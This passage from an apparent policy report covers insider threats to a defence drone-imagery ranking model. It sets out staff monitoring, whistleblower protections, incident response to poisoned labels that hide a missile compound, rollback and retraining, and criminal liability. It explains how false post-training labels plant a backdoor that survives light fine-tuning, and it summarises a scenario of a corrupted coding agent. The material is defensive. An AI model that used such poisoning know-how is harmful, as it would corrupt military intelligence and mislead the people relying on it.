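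Monitoring people also gets more intrusive as a company tries to improve it. Few employees would object to logs of who edited a label, since these are part of the job. Software for detecting resentment requires access to private messages, and perhaps to information about debts or illness. Employees who know someone reads their messages will use their own phones instead. They may also stop admitting mistakes, which makes it harder to tell an honest error from a concealed one. The insider threat team is also a risk because its members can see everybody's records, so somebody else should log what they look up.

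The insider may also want a colleague to be wrongly accused, and can use that colleague's password to make changes in their name. The physical tokens that approvers already use make this harder, and the data staff should have them too.

A whistleblower can easily look like a threat. Someone who has discovered a hidden function may copy records, ask about other people's work, complain about managers and contact outsiders. An insider threat team would notice all of that. A manager who had planted the function would have a strong reason to encourage the team's suspicions.

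### Reporting by colleagues

Colleagues often notice things that software misses. A programmer at General Dynamics found Lauffenburger's program by accident, and Tian's colleagues say they caught him in person. Staff at the imagery contractor need a way to report suspicions without going through the team lead, in addition to the direct route to the programme office that the contract provides. *Risk Reporting* also recommends a confidential channel for employees who think somebody is trying to deceive or coerce them. A labeller in debt who gets an odd offer can then ask for help before agreeing to anything.

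US law already protects many of these people. Section 4701, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, forbids DoD contractors and subcontractors to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for certain disclosures. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a DoD contract, or gross waste of DoD's money
- abuse of authority relating to a contract
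- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a contract
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

A reasonable belief can still turn out to be wrong, so a worker who finds 230 unexplained labels around one compound doesn't have to prove that anyone planted them. A bad feeling about a colleague may not be enough on its own, which is another reason to write down specific facts.

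The protection depends on whom the worker tells. The law lists members and committees of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, DoD employees who oversee the contract, law enforcement officials, courts and grand juries. It also lists anyone at the contractor whose job includes investigating or dealing with misconduct. It doesn't list journalists or friends at other companies. A worker with classified evidence must also choose someone cleared to receive it.

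A worker who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to DoD's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide and can order the contractor to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages and legal costs. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the worker can sue and ask for a jury. No employment agreement can waive these rights.

The section has a large exception for intelligence work. It doesn't protect an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor if the disclosure concerns the agency's activities or if the employee learned of the problem while working for the agency. Drone imagery is often intelligence, so the exception could apply to the imagery team, depending on which organisation placed the contract. The contractor should find out whether it applies and tell its staff before anyone needs to report a problem.

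A second weakness is that Section 4701, which forbids a reprisal even when a DoD official requests it, makes an exception if the official gave a mandatory order and had the authority to do so. Someone in the department who wanted the tool to hide evidence of a bad strike might be able to use that exception against the engineer who noticed.

Congress is considering a bill about reprisals that federal employees order against contractors' whistleblowers. The Senate passed it without objection on 21 May, according to Congressional Record's *Senate Floor* (2026). The House has passed a similar bill, but its version leaves out contractors of intelligence agencies, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) listed an amended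 form of the Senate bill for a vote on 30 November. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that the House postponed the vote that day after an objection that too few members were present. An earlier draft, the U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025), would also have protected a worker who refuses an order to break a law related to a contract. That protection would help an engineer who refuses the division head's order to install unreviewed weights, if skipping the review broke a rule.

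An executive order of 20 November complicates reporting to Congress. According to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*, contractors must immediately tell the White House and the contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch. The order doesn't mention employees, and section 4701 still protects those who go to Congress. But if a committee follows up an engineer's report by questioning the company, officials in the department the engineer suspects may hear within a day. An engineer who suspects an official may therefore prefer to start with the inspector general, because the law limits what the inspector general can disclose about people who complain of reprisals.

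### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Employees of the model's supplier may have less protection, especially if the supplier sells an ordinary commercial licence and doesn't count as a DoD subcontractor. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 to cover people at AI companies. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage employees from going to the government.

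The bill isn't law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November, after Grassley tried in late September to have the Senate pass it by unanimous consent. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law, a company's failure to deal with a specific danger, or security weaknesses that could let others steal the technology. It would offer no reward for reporting.

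Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that Congress should widen the current proposals. They point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while AI researchers have worried about risks that were not yet illegal. This objection is weaker for defence contractors, because section 4701 already covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. But the objection still applies to someone at the supplier who notices strange behaviour in a model and can't yet say what harm it might do.

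### The first day of a response

On 12 October a random check of low-ranked pictures finds a missile launcher at position 14,000. The location records show that every recent picture of that compound has ranked below 12,000 since the September update. The data records then lead to the account that changed 250 labels on two August evenings, 230 of them for places within three kilometres of each other.

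The office first preserves the evidence. Before anyone questions the team, staff from outside the contractor copy the logs, the labels, the delivered files and the weights installed on the base's computers. They record the hash of each copy and who holds it. An early question to the wrong person would give an insider time to delete messages.

Within the same hour, the contractor's security office makes the dataset and the repository read-only for everybody, which stops further changes without singling anyone out. The office then suspends the suspect account and any AI agents that use it. Staff should isolate the build server before the suspension, because some hidden functions, such as Davis Lu's program at Eaton, activate when their author's account closes.

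Next the office has to decide whether to stop the tool. Without it, analysts could look at only 500 of 20,000 pictures, or 2.5%. If the tool still brings 95% of launchers outside the compound area into the top 500, switching it off could make analysts miss far more launchers than the backdoor does. The office might therefore keep it running, cut off from every other system, while two analysts examine all pictures of the area around the compound. If the scores were guiding a weapon, the office should disconnect the weapon from them at once. The commander who depends on the tool should take part in the decision. The decision should expire after a day or two so that a temporary arrangement doesn't become permanent.

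### Finding what is affected

The four hashes recorded for each release show that the September version learned from the false labels. The August version came from an earlier training run, but the account's owner joined in March and has labelled 6,000 pictures since then. Every version since March is therefore suspect until someone checks the rest of those labels. The office should also ask whether the labelling firm or the same worker supplies other programmes.

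The affected scores matter as much as the affected files. At three flights a day, the September version has ranked about 1.2 million pictures in 20 days. Analysts can't look at them all, but the office can rank the pictures again with an older version and give analysts the ones that move from below 10,000th place into the top 500. Commanders who relied on the original rankings need to know which locations the analysts may have missed.

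Banerjee and Aarne describe an invented case in which this step is impossible. Foreign agents corrupt an AI coding agent that writes most new American software, and its maker finds out nine months later. Nobody can separate the safe code from the bad, so companies and the government have to rewrite years of work. A record of which model wrote which code would reduce the damage, because companies and the government could start with the files the corrupted agent worked on.

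The office then returns to the last version it has good reason to trust. The February version predates the worker but handles dusk pictures badly. The August version is better, but someone has to check the worker's older labels first. The office could use the February version for three days while people relabel the 6,000 pictures, which would take 100 hours at a minute each. If they find nothing wrong, it could then switch to the August version.

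The contractor's 72 hours to report began when the suspicion became reasonable, so the contractor shouldn't wait for the investigation to finish. The office tells the inspector general, the other units that use the tool and, if a crime seems possible, law enforcement. If the fault came from the supplier, other duties may apply. *Risk Reporting* notes that California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Banerjee and Aarne propose a federal centre through which AI developers and security agencies could warn each other about such threats. With such a centre, the office could reach the supplier's other customers faster than by looking for them one at a time.

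### When to retrain

Retraining is necessary only if the hidden function may be in what the model has learned.

| Where the hidden function was | How to restore the tool | Retrain? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code or build settings | Remove it and rebuild the program | Only if the altered code also ran during training |
| System prompt or tool permissions | Restore the accepted version | No |
| Weights that someone swapped after training | Reinstall the approved file | No |
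| Post-training labels | Correct the labels | Yes, starting from the supplier's weights |
| The supplier's model | Obtain a model without the fault | Yes, on the new model |
| The model, but nobody can find the source | Replace the model and recheck the data | Yes |

The team must retrain the September version from the supplier's weights, because backdoors can survive the quicker fix of training the faulty model a little more on correct labels. The new version then goes through the whole acceptance test, with extra pictures of the compound, and the same official who approves other changes must approve it. Before approving it, the official should ask how 230 false labels got past the second person who accepted the batch, since more could get past the same check if nobody can explain it.

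### Malice or error

The labels around the compound may still be an honest mistake. The chance that 230 of 250 random errors would fall within three kilometres of each other is practically zero, but honest errors can have a common cause. The investigator should first find out how the subcontractor divided the work. If it gave this labeller 2,500 pictures on those evenings, nearly all of them from that area, the concentration is only weak evidence of tampering. If the pictures came from 40 districts and the labeller changed only those around the compound, it is strong evidence.

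An instruction sheet may also have told labellers to mark farm buildings as unimportant. If so, others who used the sheet should have made the same mistake elsewhere. The investigator can have two outsiders relabel the pictures without seeing the earlier labels. If they often mark the launcher as a tractor too, the pictures are probably ambiguous.

Signs of concealment, such as a false reason in the change record, a deleted message or the use of a colleague's account, are better evidence of malice. Investigators should collect these records before they interview the labeller, so that they can check the labeller's answers against them. They also need to establish whether the labeller made the changes, since an AI agent or someone with a stolen password could have acted under the labeller's name.

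The strength of evidence the office needs depends on the action it is considering. A reasonable suspicion is enough to withdraw a version, because a mistaken withdrawal means a few days of worse rankings. Dismissing someone requires much better evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The office may be right to discard the model even if it never learns whether the labels were deliberate. If the labeller turns out to be innocent, the contractor should restore their access and tell everyone who knew about the suspension that the labeller has been cleared.

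### Criminal liability

Das went to prison, but the main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, remains largely untested against employees who use permitted access to alter a model. One part of the Act punishes people who exceed their authorised access to a computer, and the Supreme Court read that part narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in exchange for money, and the Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database for his work. A labeller who is entitled to edit labels could make a similar argument.

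Another part of the act suits hidden functions better. It punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or a command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. An employee who was allowed to log in can still be guilty if he was not allowed to cause the damage. A court would have to decide whether a model that ranks 99.9% of pictures correctly has been damaged, and whether a false label is unauthorised when the person who entered it was employed to enter labels. A written rule that nobody may change a label without a recorded request would help prosecutors show that the false label was unauthorised.

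Prosecutors would also have to prove intent. The code that Das planted had no innocent purpose, but any one of 230 wrong labels could be an honest mistake, and no expert can point to the weights that encode the hidden function. Some evidence may be classified, and DoD might rather lose a conviction than explain in court how its analysts find launchers.

The government could instead sue the company under the False Claims Act, a civil law. Legal 500 notes that a whistleblower can bring such a case on the government's behalf and may receive part of the money. The suit could succeed if the division head knew about the hidden function and still billed DoD as if the tool met the contract. If the labeller also deceived the company, it would be much harder to show that the company knowingly made a false claim.
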